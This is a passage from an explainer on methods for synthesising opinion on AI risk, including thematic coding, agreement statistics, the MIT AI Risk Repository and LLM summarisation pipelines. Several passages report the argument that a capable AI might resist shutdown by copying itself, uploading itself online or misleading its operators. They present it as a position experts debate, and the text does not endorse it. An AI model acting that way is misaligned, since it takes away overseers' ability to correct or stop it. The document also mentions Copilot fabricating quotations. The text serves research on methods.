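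The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy non-profit, says the slogan that rulemaking is not a plebiscite is a red herring. As evidence that people want to take part in government, it cites more than 4 million comments on a 2014 climate rule for power plants and more than 20 million on internet regulation in 2017. But it acknowledges reports of bots and of comments submitted in the names of people who never sent them.

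The rule on significant comments still depends on an official recognising a good argument. Levin cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who argues that officials tend to listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. An ordinary citizen with a decisive point is legally entitled to an answer, but she may have to present it as a lawyer would before anyone notices it.

The duty applies when an agency issues a rule. The request for information behind the 2025 AI Action Plan proposed no rule, so the government could ignore any of the responses without explaining why. The same was true of the 2024 US consultation on AI models with downloadable weights, which led to a report. In both cases, whether a good argument made by only one respondent reached decision-makers depended on the people who read and summarised the responses.

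### Reflexive thematic analysis

The law requires officials to answer important arguments but gives no procedure for finding them. Psychologists and sociologists have written several such procedures. The best known is by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who now call it reflexive thematic analysis. "Reflexive" means that researchers examine how their own training, values and assumptions shape what they see in the text. Braun and Clarke's 2006 paper on the method had more than 120,000 citations when they looked back on it in *Everything changes… well some things do*.

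The table applies the approach's six phases to the six invented answers about an AI disaster, which range from A's trust in regulators to F's fear of a system that nobody can switch off.

| Phase | What the analyst does | With the six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarising yourself with the dataset | Reads everything, more than once, and notes first impressions | Notices that most answers are about people more than about technology |
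| Coding | Gives a short label to each passage that bears on the question | "Regulators learn from accidents" (A), "users will hold back" (B), "racing cuts tests" (E) |
| Generating initial themes | Groups labels that seem to share an idea | Puts A and B under "people will be careful" |
| Developing and reviewing themes | Checks the groups against all the answers, and reworks or drops them | Sees that D (untested systems in poor countries) and E (racing) describe the same care, but missing |
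| Refining, defining and naming themes | Writes down what each theme claims and what it excludes | "Safety depends on someone saying no" |
| Writing up | Argues for the themes, with quotations | Explains that for F, saying no would come too late |

Braun and Clarke use the word "phases" because analysts go back and forth between them, and a problem in the fourth may send someone back to the second. They also renamed the third phase. Its 2006 name, "searching for themes", led people to imagine themes as objects hidden in the data. Braun and Clarke hold that analysts generate themes by thinking about the text.

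They also distinguish a theme from a topic summary, which collects everything people said on one subject. Their example is clothes shopping for disabled people with limited mobility. A section called "barriers" could list steps, narrow aisles, high shelves and missing toilets, which share only that heading. A theme about ableism in the built environment would use much of the same material to make a point. For the six experts, "sources of AI risk" would be a topic summary, which an analyst could have planned before reading the answers, while "safety depends on someone saying no" would be a theme, which could only come from reading them.

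Many researchers check thematic coding by asking two people to label the same passages and measuring how often they agree. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*, which explains Braun and Clarke's approach, treats this as a separate kind of thematic analysis, with a structured codebook and several independent coders. In a 2023 editorial that the blogger Mirjam Glessmer quotes in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, Braun and Clarke "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". They argue that a text has no single fixed meaning for two coders to agree on, and that the analyst's background is a resource. An engineer who has run a hospital in a poor country might well build the main theme around D and see something that a London policy analyst would miss. Many people in this tradition also signed an open letter in 2025 rejecting generative AI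 for such work, because the researcher's own judgment is important to it.

An analyst who denies that coding can be accurate can still reject some readings. If an analyst writes that F trusts regulators, anyone can look at F's answer and see that this is wrong. But rereading the six answers won't settle whether restraint or geography is the better main theme. The approach therefore suits questions about what experts' positions have in common or where they diverge.

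### Meta-ethnography

By the 1980s there were many ethnographies, which are detailed accounts by researchers who had spent long periods in a school or community, and averaging them made no sense. In 1988 George Noblit and Dwight Hare, two sociologists of education, proposed meta-ethnography, a way of combining such studies while taking account of where each one came from. It is now common in health research. *A methodological systematic review of meta-ethnography conduct* (France, Uny and colleagues, 2019) examined 57 publications on how to do it.

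The analyst starts by choosing a question, selecting studies and reading them repeatedly. She then lists the main concepts in each study, compares the lists and decides how the studies relate. Next she translates the studies into one another, which means asking whether a concept in one appears in another under a different name. Noblit and Hare's formula for this was "one case is like another, except that". She then looks for wider ideas that cover several translations, and finally writes up the result. Comparing the studies can lead to three kinds of synthesis.

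A reciprocal synthesis combines studies that describe similar things. Suppose AI engineers in one interview study complain of "release pressure", and safety testers in another talk about "running out of clock". The analyst might decide that both groups mean the company's launch date, but that engineers accept it as normal while testers blame it for missed faults. She would include that difference in her account of the shared idea.

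A refutational synthesis is for studies that contradict each other. The analyst sets out each account in its own terms, then tries to explain the contradiction by asking what each side assumes and what motivates it, rather than looking for a middle position. France and colleagues cite Ruth Garside's synthesis on heavy menstrual bleeding, which found a gap between a biomedical model and the lay model held by women with the condition. Merging the two would have produced a definition that neither doctors nor patients used.

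A merged summary would hide contradictions in expert opinion on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked experts whether we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.76, which looks like mild doubt. Academics averaged 2.93 and people in industry 2.71, but the safety researchers, fewer than a dozen people, averaged 1.29. Correlations among the answers suggested two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

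A refutational synthesis of interviews with the two camps might contrast their views of shutdown. People who see AI as a tool think turning it off is like closing a program and only requires someone at the keyboard. People who see it as an agent think a capable system with a goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, so it may first copy itself or mislead its operators. The analyst would conclude that the two sides mean different things by shutdown, rather than that experts are "moderately sceptical" about it. The difference comes from a disagreement about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own, and researchers can look for evidence on that question.

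In a line-of-argument synthesis, each study covers part of a subject and the analyst works out what they imply about the whole. Suppose that in one study testers say they rely on engineers to delay a launch if tests go badly, in another engineers say they rely on regulators to set limits, and in a third regulators say they rely on the testers' reports. Together, the studies show that each group is counting on another to stop a dangerous release, which none of them shows alone.

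Noblit and Hare presented these mainly as alternatives, but France and colleagues recommend using all three in the same project. In practice, analysts usually focus on what studies share. Published refutational syntheses are rare, and the review found only two among its 57 publications. The method can therefore keep contradictory accounts apart only if the analyst looks for contradictions.

The study that analysts read first could also strongly influence how they understand the rest. Some begin with the earliest study and others with the one richest in ideas, but nobody has formally compared the options. Meta-ethnography needs studies with developed concepts and enough context to interpret them, which rules out most one-paragraph comments in a docket. One team with 77 accounts found comparing them one by one unmanageable. For AI risk, the method is best suited to combining a few good interview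 studies.

### The ranking of reviews in medicine

Many guides in medicine rank kinds of evidence, and interpretive work ranks low. Systematic reviews, in which researchers ask a narrow question, search exhaustively, exclude studies by fixed criteria and often pool the results with a formula, are near the top. Narrative reviews, in which an expert chooses and interprets the literature, are lower. In *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?* (2018), Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud argue that this ranking is a mistake because the two do different jobs. Some problems, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, need data, while others need clarification and insight. For the second kind, a narrative review aims at what they call "plausible truth", an argument that convinces other experts.

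They also question whether a fixed procedure removes bias. Bias means distorting an objective comparison, but someone has to choose the comparison, and that choice affects the result before any search begins. A Norwegian study of reviews written for policymakers found that the evidence in most of them covered only a fraction of the relevant policy questions.

Their best example is telehealth for heart failure, which means monitoring patients at a distance. The literature included 32 systematic reviews, seven reviews of those reviews and six very large trials, and almost all concluded that researchers needed to run more trials of the same kind. Trisha Greenhalgh read the same literature interpretively and found neglected questions about patients' other illnesses, what patients wanted, and how clinics would have to reorganise. She concluded that another trial comparing telehealth with no telehealth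 was unlikely to explain why so few clinics used it.

The example comes from one of the three people making the argument, so it isn't an independent test. The argument also concerns published research, which readers can look up, whereas interviews and private rationales often go unpublished. But surveys of AI risk have the same problem, since readers can't tell from another median which disaster the experts have in mind.

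Critics say that narrative reviewers can pick the evidence that suits them. Greenhalgh and colleagues accept this criticism as legitimate, and reply that a good reviewer selects judiciously, considering what matters for policy. That reply is incomplete because an outsider can't tell judicious selection from convenient selection without seeing what the reviewer left out.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

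In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's *Interviews* page, there were 97 conversations. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were academics, and 38 were doctoral students. The interviews took 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, and Gates paid the participants. Gates (2022) explained in a talk at Stanford that the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so that researchers worried about those risks would not be more likely to accept.

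Gates began with broad questions about the benefits and dangers of AI and what the world would look like in at least 50 years, and then came to three core questions:

- When, if ever, will we get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the mental abilities to do a job such as a chief executive's?
- Is it a good argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous? (This is the alignment problem.)
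- Is it a good argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, because they could not reach their goals otherwise? (This is the argument from instrumental incentives.)

The conversations were closer to a debate than to a questionnaire. When someone said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that it might foresee this and upload itself to the internet. When someone said that humans have alignment problems with each other too, Gates replied that humans share a biology and that few of them have much power. These replies tested whether an objection was a considered view or a first thought, which is hard to do with a questionnaire.

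An interviewer can also explain an idea before asking about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the third question, or had only heard the name. Most of the experts would have been guessing if they had rated the term on a form.

Gates's collaborators then tagged common responses in the transcripts and counted them. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said that AGI would happen and 30 said that it would not; nine said both. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. A survey that allowed only one answer would not have recorded this, but the transcripts show how unsettled many of these opinions were and what people said as they moved from one to the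 other.

The reasons are more informative than the totals. Researchers who rejected the alignment argument said that companies would test systems before release, that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that nobody would design the goals so badly, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Some who rejected the shutdown argument expected humans or other AIs to watch over the system. The tags list these as separate objections, but a reader using Braun and Clarke's approach might notice that several depend on the same belief, that somebody will see the danger in time and act on it, and might build a theme around that.

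Some researchers were unconcerned only because they thought it was too early to work on safety, since nobody yet knew what kind of system AGI would be. On a questionnaire they would look the same as people who think advanced AI can never be dangerous, but by their own reasoning they should take the problem more seriously as AGI gets closer. Similarly, the most common reason people gave for saying that AGI would never arrive was that they could not see it coming from the progress at the time, and later progress could invalidate that reason.

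Counting the tags was partly thematic coding, so the results depended on the team's choices. One person, who had not done the interviews, did most of the tagging, and nobody checked all of it. The team recorded anyone who had ever called the alignment argument valid as accepting it, which gives 55 out of 95. If it had recorded anyone who had ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, at most 37 would have counted as accepting. Gates also tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 researchers with an answer to that question, 13 were potentially interested, but this is weak evidence about the 42 without an answer.

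The debating style also had the drawback of influencing the beliefs it was used to study. Of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up email five or six months later, 42 (51%) reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) that it had led them to do something new in their work. Most survey designers would reject a questionnaire that had such an effect on half its respondents. Gates thinks that AGI is likely within our lifetimes and that the world is investing too little in safety, so the pressure on researchers came mostly from one direction.

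*Big Picture AI Safety* draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how the field's ideas fit together. The interviews were meant to bring out thoughts too vague or intuitive for a survey. The interviewees already worked on safety, so the project shows how that community thinks, not what AI researchers in general believe.

### Objections and safeguards

An account that depends on one reader's judgment may reflect the reader as much as the experts. Defenders of close reading answer that the reader can keep an audit trail, a dated record of what she noticed, which labels she changed and why. In a review by France and colleagues, two team members each kept an analysis journal, separately worked out the key themes in the most difficult phases, then compared notes and wrote a joint account. They also presented early findings to outside academics, lay people and Noblit himself. A critic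 can use such a record to find where she would have decided differently, but it doesn't show that a second team starting from scratch would have reached the same conclusions.

Defenders and critics disagree most about replication. Reflexive analysts don't expect two teams to produce the same themes, and Nguyen-Trung and Friese, whose 2026 paper Glessmer discusses, describe agreement scores as a measure borrowed from a different theory of knowledge. That position is consistent for a scholar who offers one interpretation among several, but it is less help to a minister, who will get a single summary and needs to know whether another analyst would have told her something else. She could commission two independent analyses of the same material and publish both, which would at least show her which conclusions depended on the analyst.

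Another worry is that an analyst with a thesis can find a striking quotation to support it. Braun and Clarke's *15-Point Checklist Criteria for Good Thematic Analysis Process*, from 2006, warns against themes based on "a few vivid examples" and calls for equal attention to every item. The usual safeguard is to search for contrary cases. An analyst claiming that machine learning researchers dismiss the alignment problem would have to account for the 55 in Gates's study who called the argument valid at some point. But the person searching is usually the one whose thesis is at stake, and the shortage of refutational syntheses suggests that many analysts don't search very hard.

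Publishing the full texts is the strongest safeguard, because readers do not have to trust the analyst's selection. Gates first released *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a set of 11 conversations with the approximate script and informal notes. Eventually 83 of the 97 researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, and the project invites others to tag them more systematically. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews, and turned the top nine into statements for survey respondents to rate. One statement was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed.

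Ten of Gates's interviewees refused to have their words put online and four never replied, so outsiders can't check what those 14 said. Dockets mostly avoid this problem, because governments usually publish the comments.

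## Coding comments into themes and counting them

Few people can check a summary against ten thousand comments, even when a government publishes them all. Thematic coding makes checking easier. If the analyst publishes her codebook and the label she gave each comment, a sceptic can draw fifty comments at random, apply the same definitions and see how often his labels match hers. If he thinks a definition is wrong, he can change it and recount.

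Counting also limits what a curator can claim about how common a view is. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 comments on AI, mostly from members of the public, and twelve describe children becoming attached to chatbots. Those twelve may be the most moving, and a curator who has just read them could easily write "many commenters" without meaning to mislead. With a count next to the theme, she has to report 1.2%. She also can't quietly leave out copyright because it doesn't interest her if the count shows that 300 people raised it.

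Analysts often don't publish their codebooks. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) examined 956 articles from four leading psychology journals in 2020 and 2021. In 200 of them, researchers had coded open-ended material by hand. Of those 200, 79% reported how well the coders agreed, but only 36% supplied a codebook, and only 23% supplied one that described most categories and gave examples where needed.

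### From a sample to a table of shares

The analyst first has to decide whether to label whole comments, paragraphs or single claims. If she labels whole comments, a university's forty-page submission counts the same as a one-line email.

She then drafts codes, or short labels, from a sample. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review software changes written by AI, two researchers separately read the same random sample of 100 written answers and noted recurring ideas. They compared their lists and merged them into one codebook.

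Three invented codebook entries for the ministry's docket could look like this:

| Code | Definition | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | The commenter expects AI to reduce jobs or pay | Don't use it for a comment that calls such fears exaggerated |
| Deliberate misuse | The commenter expects people to use AI to harm others | Use it for fraud, but not for a chatbot's honest mistakes |
| Loss of control | The commenter expects people to be unable to stop or correct an AI system | Don't use it for a company that could stop its system but chooses not to |

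Next, two people label the same comments separately, which researchers call double-coding. They often do this for only part of the material. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, a study of a teaching method, cites 10–25% as typical. The coders then measure how well they agreed and discuss the comments they labelled differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a third person with more than 20 years in software engineering settled the disagreements the two coders couldn't resolve.

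Coders often disagree because a definition is vague, so they revise the codebook and try again, though this doesn't always improve agreement. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, clarified its definitions and added rules about which label takes precedence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.82 for one set of answers but fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for the other.

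Once the codebook is stable, the coders apply it to every comment and report the share with each code. The share depends on the denominator. If 120 comments mention job loss, that is 12% of all 1,000 comments but 15% of the 800 that mention any risk.

### Codes fixed in advance and codes drawn from the text

Analysts can also take their codes from an existing scheme. The Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks what governments pay attention to, has a master codebook of topics and subtopics for use across countries. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) used this codebook to test how reliably ChatGPT assigns codes to text. Fixed codes make results easier to compare, because if two ministries use the same scheme, or one ministry uses it twice, differences in each theme's share of comments can't come from differences in the list of themes.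 They also stop an analyst from inventing a category to suit a conclusion she has already reached.

A drawback of using a fixed list of themes is that coders can't count a theme that isn't on it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used thousands of news articles to study how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. They started from a scheme that MIT researchers had built from 831 safety measures in published frameworks. It had no separate category for denying responsibility, which companies do but which isn't a safety measure. Popchanovska and colleagues added categories for denial, legal action, financial remedies and the withdrawal of products or features. When a language model then labelled the responses, between 37% and 42% of the labels fell in the added subcategories, depending on the database. The original scheme would have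 captured some of these responses, because some of the new subcategories overlap with old ones.

Codes drawn from the text avoid this problem but make comparison harder. Of two teams reading the same docket, one might find "job loss" in 12% of comments and the other "economic insecurity" in 19%, and a reader can't tell whether the two labels cover the same comments. Many projects therefore start with a published scheme and add codes when the material doesn't fit.

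### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comments on which two coders made the same decision. This can be misleading because coders also agree by chance, especially about a theme that both of them rarely use. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each coder had used each label the same number of times but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

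Suppose two coders look for a rare theme in the ministry's 1,000 comments. Each marks ten comments, but only five are the same.

| | Coder 2 marks the theme | Coder 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 marks the theme | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder 1 does not | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Two coders each marked 10 of 1,000 comments as containing a theme. They made the same decision on 990 comments, so raw agreement is 99%. By chance, both would mark a comment 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, and neither would mark it 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 98.02%, and kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49. If each coder had marked 500 comments and they had still differed on ten, raw agreement would also be 99%, but kappa would be 0.98.

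The coders agree that the theme is rare, but each missed half of the comments the other marked. The totals would not show this, since both coders would report 1%. The true share is probably higher. If all the marked comments belong to the theme and the coders overlook comments independently, each finds about half of the relevant comments. The docket would then contain about 20, including about five that neither coder noticed.

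*The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* reports similar figures. Its two coders agreed on 97.85% of the material and had a kappa of 0.41.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if all the coders' labels were pooled and dealt out at random. In the example, Dₒ is 1% and Dₑ is about 1.98%, so alpha is 0.495, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works for any number of coders, allows for comments that some coders skipped, and can treat a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" as worse than one between "mild" and "moderate". *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a project with three language models as coders that used alpha for overall agreement and kappa for each pair, to see whether one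 pair accounted for most of the agreement.

The choice of statistic can matter a great deal for rare themes. Halpin's *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* discusses several statistics, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.99 for the ten-comment example, so an analyst could truthfully report either 0.49 or 0.99 for the same labels. Readers need to know which statistic she used, and preferably see the table of counts too.

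There is also no standard threshold for agreement between coders. The target in *From Fixed to Flexible* was 0.60. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required at least 0.90 for 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for 220 narrower ones, partly because insisting on very high agreement can make the coding less valid. For example, coders would agree almost perfectly on whether a comment contains the word "jobs", but the ministry would learn little from that about what the commenter thinks of jobs.

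Analysts can also inflate kappa without intending to. In simulations, Conry-Murray and colleagues found that kappa rises when researchers test agreement repeatedly, or when they add a category for missing answers, which coders can agree on without interpreting anything. They call this "kappa-hacking". If two coders have a 20% chance of passing an agreement test by luck and can keep drawing new samples, their chance of passing within five attempts is 67%. Reporting every attempt would largely solve this problem. Dropping themes on which coders disagree also makes the remaining themes look more reliable, and the dropped themes may have been the subtle ones.

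### How sampling loses rare themes

A random sample of comments is good for estimating how often a common theme comes up, but much worse for finding out which themes exist. If 30% of comments mention job loss, a sample of 300 will usually give a figure within about five points of that.

If a share q of comments contains a theme, the chance that a random sample of n comments includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A theme found in 0.5% of comments would appear in about 50 comments in a docket the size of the 2025 AI Action Plan's.

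| Size of sample | Chance the theme appears at least once | Chance it appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 300 | 78% | 44% |
| 600 | 95% | 80% |

The last column matters because coders look for recurring ideas and may dismiss a single comment as an oddity. An analyst who drafts a codebook from 100 comments would probably not see this theme while writing it. The final table could then omit those 50 people even if coders read every comment, because the coders would have no label for the theme.

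Agreement on rare themes is also hard to measure from a random sample. If a theme is in 1% of 1,000 comments, a double-coded sample of 200 should contain about two examples, too few for a useful kappa. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) had this problem with a type of claim that occurred in 5.7% of posts, or about six in a random hundred. It instead sampled 50 posts that the first coder had marked as containing the claim and 50 that the coder hadn't. This gave enough examples, but as the paper acknowledges, the resulting kappa doesn't estimate agreement across all the posts.

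For rare themes, it is safer for both coders to read every comment and then discuss each one that either of them marked. In the ten-comment example, they would discuss only 15 comments.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest well-known coding project on AI risk, the AI Risk Repository, sorts published documents instead of comments. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain this database of 1,725 risks, drawn from 74 existing lists and classifications of AI risks. These come from academics, companies, governments and non-profits, so the database shows which risks people who write such documents think are worth listing. It includes only lists in English.

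Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, explain how they built the scheme. They copied risks from the frameworks in the original wording as far as possible and then looked for an existing classification to start from. They chose one by Laura Weidinger and colleagues from 2022, which had six areas of risk from language models, including misinformation and malicious use. Alexander Saeri then tested and revised it in three rounds:

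- He coded 100 risks, and many didn't fit. The most common misfits concerned failures of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The team added a seventh area, for AI safety and system failures, and several new subcategories.
- He coded another 100 and rechecked the first set. The team then reworded the categories so that they applied to AI in general, as the original scheme covered only language models.
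- He coded the remaining 577 and showed the result to his co-authors. They split "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" in two, because it mixed how AI systems behave with what they are able to do. The new subcategory was "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

In December 2024 the scheme had seven domains and 23 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). A later update, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarised, added a 24th, for risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The team has assigned 1,506 (87%) of the 1,725 risks now in the database to a subdomain. The rest were too vague or didn't fit the team's definition of a risk.

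The team also classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after an AI system is put into use. Coders can choose "other" for each of these questions, and they did so for intention in 30% of risks.

The AI Risk Repository documents the development of its codebook better than most projects do. Anyone can look up the original wording of a risk and disagree with its label. But only one person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people outside the team would choose the same categories. The scheme therefore has no kappa, although other researchers now rely on it. The starting point may also have influenced the result, because the team adapted a scheme by Weidinger and colleagues, who also wrote three of the 74 frameworks.

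The rule for overlapping risks has a larger effect. Slattery and colleagues say that many risks belong in several subdomains, but they put each one only in the "single most relevant category". Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or malicious use. Under this rule, each risk counts once and the shares add up to 100%. However, someone who looks up one subdomain will miss relevant risks filed under another, and each subdomain's count depends on how one coder resolved the close cases.

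Claims about gaps in the literature depend on the same coding decisions. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. A framework that discusses an AI system helping someone build a bioweapon might be coded under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" but not under "dangerous capabilities". It would then appear to have a gap that a second label would have filled.

The overlap affected the later Delphi study, in which experts rated the 24 subdomains one by one. Saeri and colleagues note that AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of these subdomains. The experts put both among the five most severe risks, perhaps because they feared two different things, or perhaps because many of them were thinking of bioweapons both times.

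### Whether categories flatten arguments

Critics object that codes record which subjects people raise but lose what they argue. Suppose two commenters write that companies skip safety tests. One blames a race between companies and wants the government to relax competition law so that they can agree to slow down. The other blames the dominance of a few giants and wants the government to break them up. A coder might give both comments the codes "competition" and "safety testing", although they call for opposite policies. Conry-Murray and colleagues, who favour coding, accept that it can lose the meaning people tried to convey, and that agreement statistics can give an "illusion of objectivity".

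Better codes would solve part of the problem. "Relax competition law" and "break up large companies" are as easy to define as "competition", and they record a position as well as a subject. But the table would still leave out people's reasons, so a reader could see how many people want large companies broken up without learning that some want this to improve safety.

Allowing several codes for each text lets an analyst count how often two codes appear together, which helps to show connections between themes. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, uses a version of the MIT scheme but allows more than one domain for each incident, so a deepfake scam could count as both misinformation and fraud. Analysts can lose this benefit when they report the results. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' experiences with AI, gave each online post one main theme and up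 to two secondary ones, but calculated how common each theme was from the main themes only.

An "other" code preserves views that the codebook's writers didn't foresee, provided somebody reads every comment that gets it. A coder could have given invented expert D's answer an "other" label as well as "hasty deployment", and whoever read the "other" pile would have found the worry about poor countries. If 5% of a docket of 10,068 comments got the code, reading them would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. If nobody reads them, the analyst is in effect discarding unusual comments. *AI Is Turning Too Human* left 1,241 of its 12,324 posts (10.1%) out of its analysis of themes because they had too little context to classify. Many of those posts were probably uninformative, but a reader can't confirm that from the percentages alone.

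Reading the comments coded "other" is useful mainly if the analyst then revises the codebook, and the count for a new code is incomplete until someone relabels the older material. In the MIT repository, for example, Slattery and colleagues report that only five of the 74 frameworks (7%) cover the subdomain of risks from interacting AI systems, and they suggest that future frameworks give these risks more attention. All five were among the last 14 to enter the database. Interest in the subject may be that recent, but if the team didn't recheck the older entries after creating the subdomain, 7% could be too low. At two minutes a comment, one more pass through the 10,068 comments would take a single coder about 336 hours, and double-coding would take twice as long.

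## Summarising and classifying with language models

A language model can cheaply relabel ten thousand comments each time someone improves the codebook, which would be too much work for most teams to do by hand. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 models on interpretive coding and found that several of the best low-cost ones could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. An analyst who decides in the final week to split one code into two can relabel every comment overnight.

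Low cost also removes the need for sampling. Analysts who code by hand often draft their themes from a sample and so miss some of the rare ones, but a model can read every comment before the analysts settle on a list of themes. It also works from the same written definition for every comment, whereas a tired coder may skim or gradually change her idea of what counts as "hasty deployment". Governments have a lot of this work to do. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025).

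Haman found that the best cheap models matched the reference labels about 97–99% of the time. He kept only the labels on which three of the strongest models available agreed, and then checked them himself. This leaves out posts on which good readers might differ, so the result shows that cheap models can match expensive ones on fairly clear cases. Small models that run on an ordinary computer did much worse with sarcasm, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, matched only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic items. A research group that wants to keep experts' private rationales on its own machines might well choose a model of that size, which could then classify an expert's sarcasm as her real opinion.

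### Where pipelines lose material

Analysts build language-model pipelines in several ways, and governments, including Canada's, already use them on AI consultations. The simplest puts all the texts into one prompt and asks for a summary. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so analysts may have to leave out part of a very large docket. Even when everything fits, the summary doesn't show which comments shaped it. A reader who learns from it that many commenters fear losing their jobs can't tell whether that is based on 300 comments or on the first 30.

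De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, discusses a test in which the qualitative researcher Tanisha Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot whole sets of interviews and asked for a complete thematic analysis in one go. One set covered 12 parents and 21 practitioners, and the original researchers had found ten themes and 18 subthemes across the two groups. In September 2024 Copilot returned eight themes, all about the parents. It also gave eight quotations, but it had made up seven and altered the other.

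De Paoli blames the design of the test, saying that Jowsey and colleagues put in too much text at once, asked for all six phases of the analysis in a single prompt, and made little attempt to improve the prompt after seeing the result. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so a repeat would probably go better. A simple program can catch invented quotations by searching the original texts for each one.

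A pipeline can also work in stages, summarising each comment or batch of comments and then summarising the summaries. A 2025 post on a Microsoft site describes the first stage for the AI Action Plan docket. The writer used several models and a little code to turn the documents into structured summaries within a few hours. Each comment gets its own prompt in this approach, but every stage discards something that later stages can't recover. If an expert isn't worried as long as nobody connects AI systems to the power grid, the first stage might shorten her answer to "not worried about AI", and the final summary would then treat her as an optimist.

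Summarising comments in batches makes rare concerns especially easy to lose. Suppose 12 of a ministry's 1,000 comments describe children becoming attached to chatbots, and the pipeline summarises the comments in 20 random batches of 50. On average, about 11 batches would contain no such comment, seven would contain one, and two would contain more than one. If each batch summary mentions only points that at least two people made, the concern would appear in about two of the 20 summaries, and the final stage might drop it as peculiar to those batches. If all 12 comments had arrived on the same day and the pipeline took them in order, they would probably make up a quarter of one batch and feature prominently in its summary. So the order of the comments can affect the result, whereas it would not affect a simple count.

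Other pipelines use a model to split each comment into separate claims, ideally keeping the sentence each claim comes from. Software then converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups claims with similar embeddings. Another model call writes a label for each group, and the software counts how many people made a claim in it. This design lets a reader trace "job loss, 120 people" back to the sentences behind it.

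Material can still disappear at each step. Extraction may miss a claim or cut off its conditions. Grouping may put "the government should relax competition law" in the same group as "the government should enforce competition law", because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. A label that suits most of a group may misdescribe the rest, and analysts often merge or discard the smallest groups to keep the list readable. Counting claims instead of people would also inflate the influence of long submissions, since a forty-page document might contain sixty claims and an email only one.

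Alternatively, the analyst can write a list of yes-or-no questions and have the model answer each one for every comment. Because the model doesn't group or condense the comments, one odd answer affects only one cell of a table, and anyone can check that cell by reading the comment. The model applies the same questions to every comment, however long or badly written. But like a fixed codebook, this method misses topics that nobody thought to ask about, such as the 12 comments about children and chatbots, although adding a question later is easy.

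Whatever the design, people can write submissions intended to steer an automated summary. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied this risk in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British experiment in public deliberation.

### Imbue's analysis of comments on AI accountability

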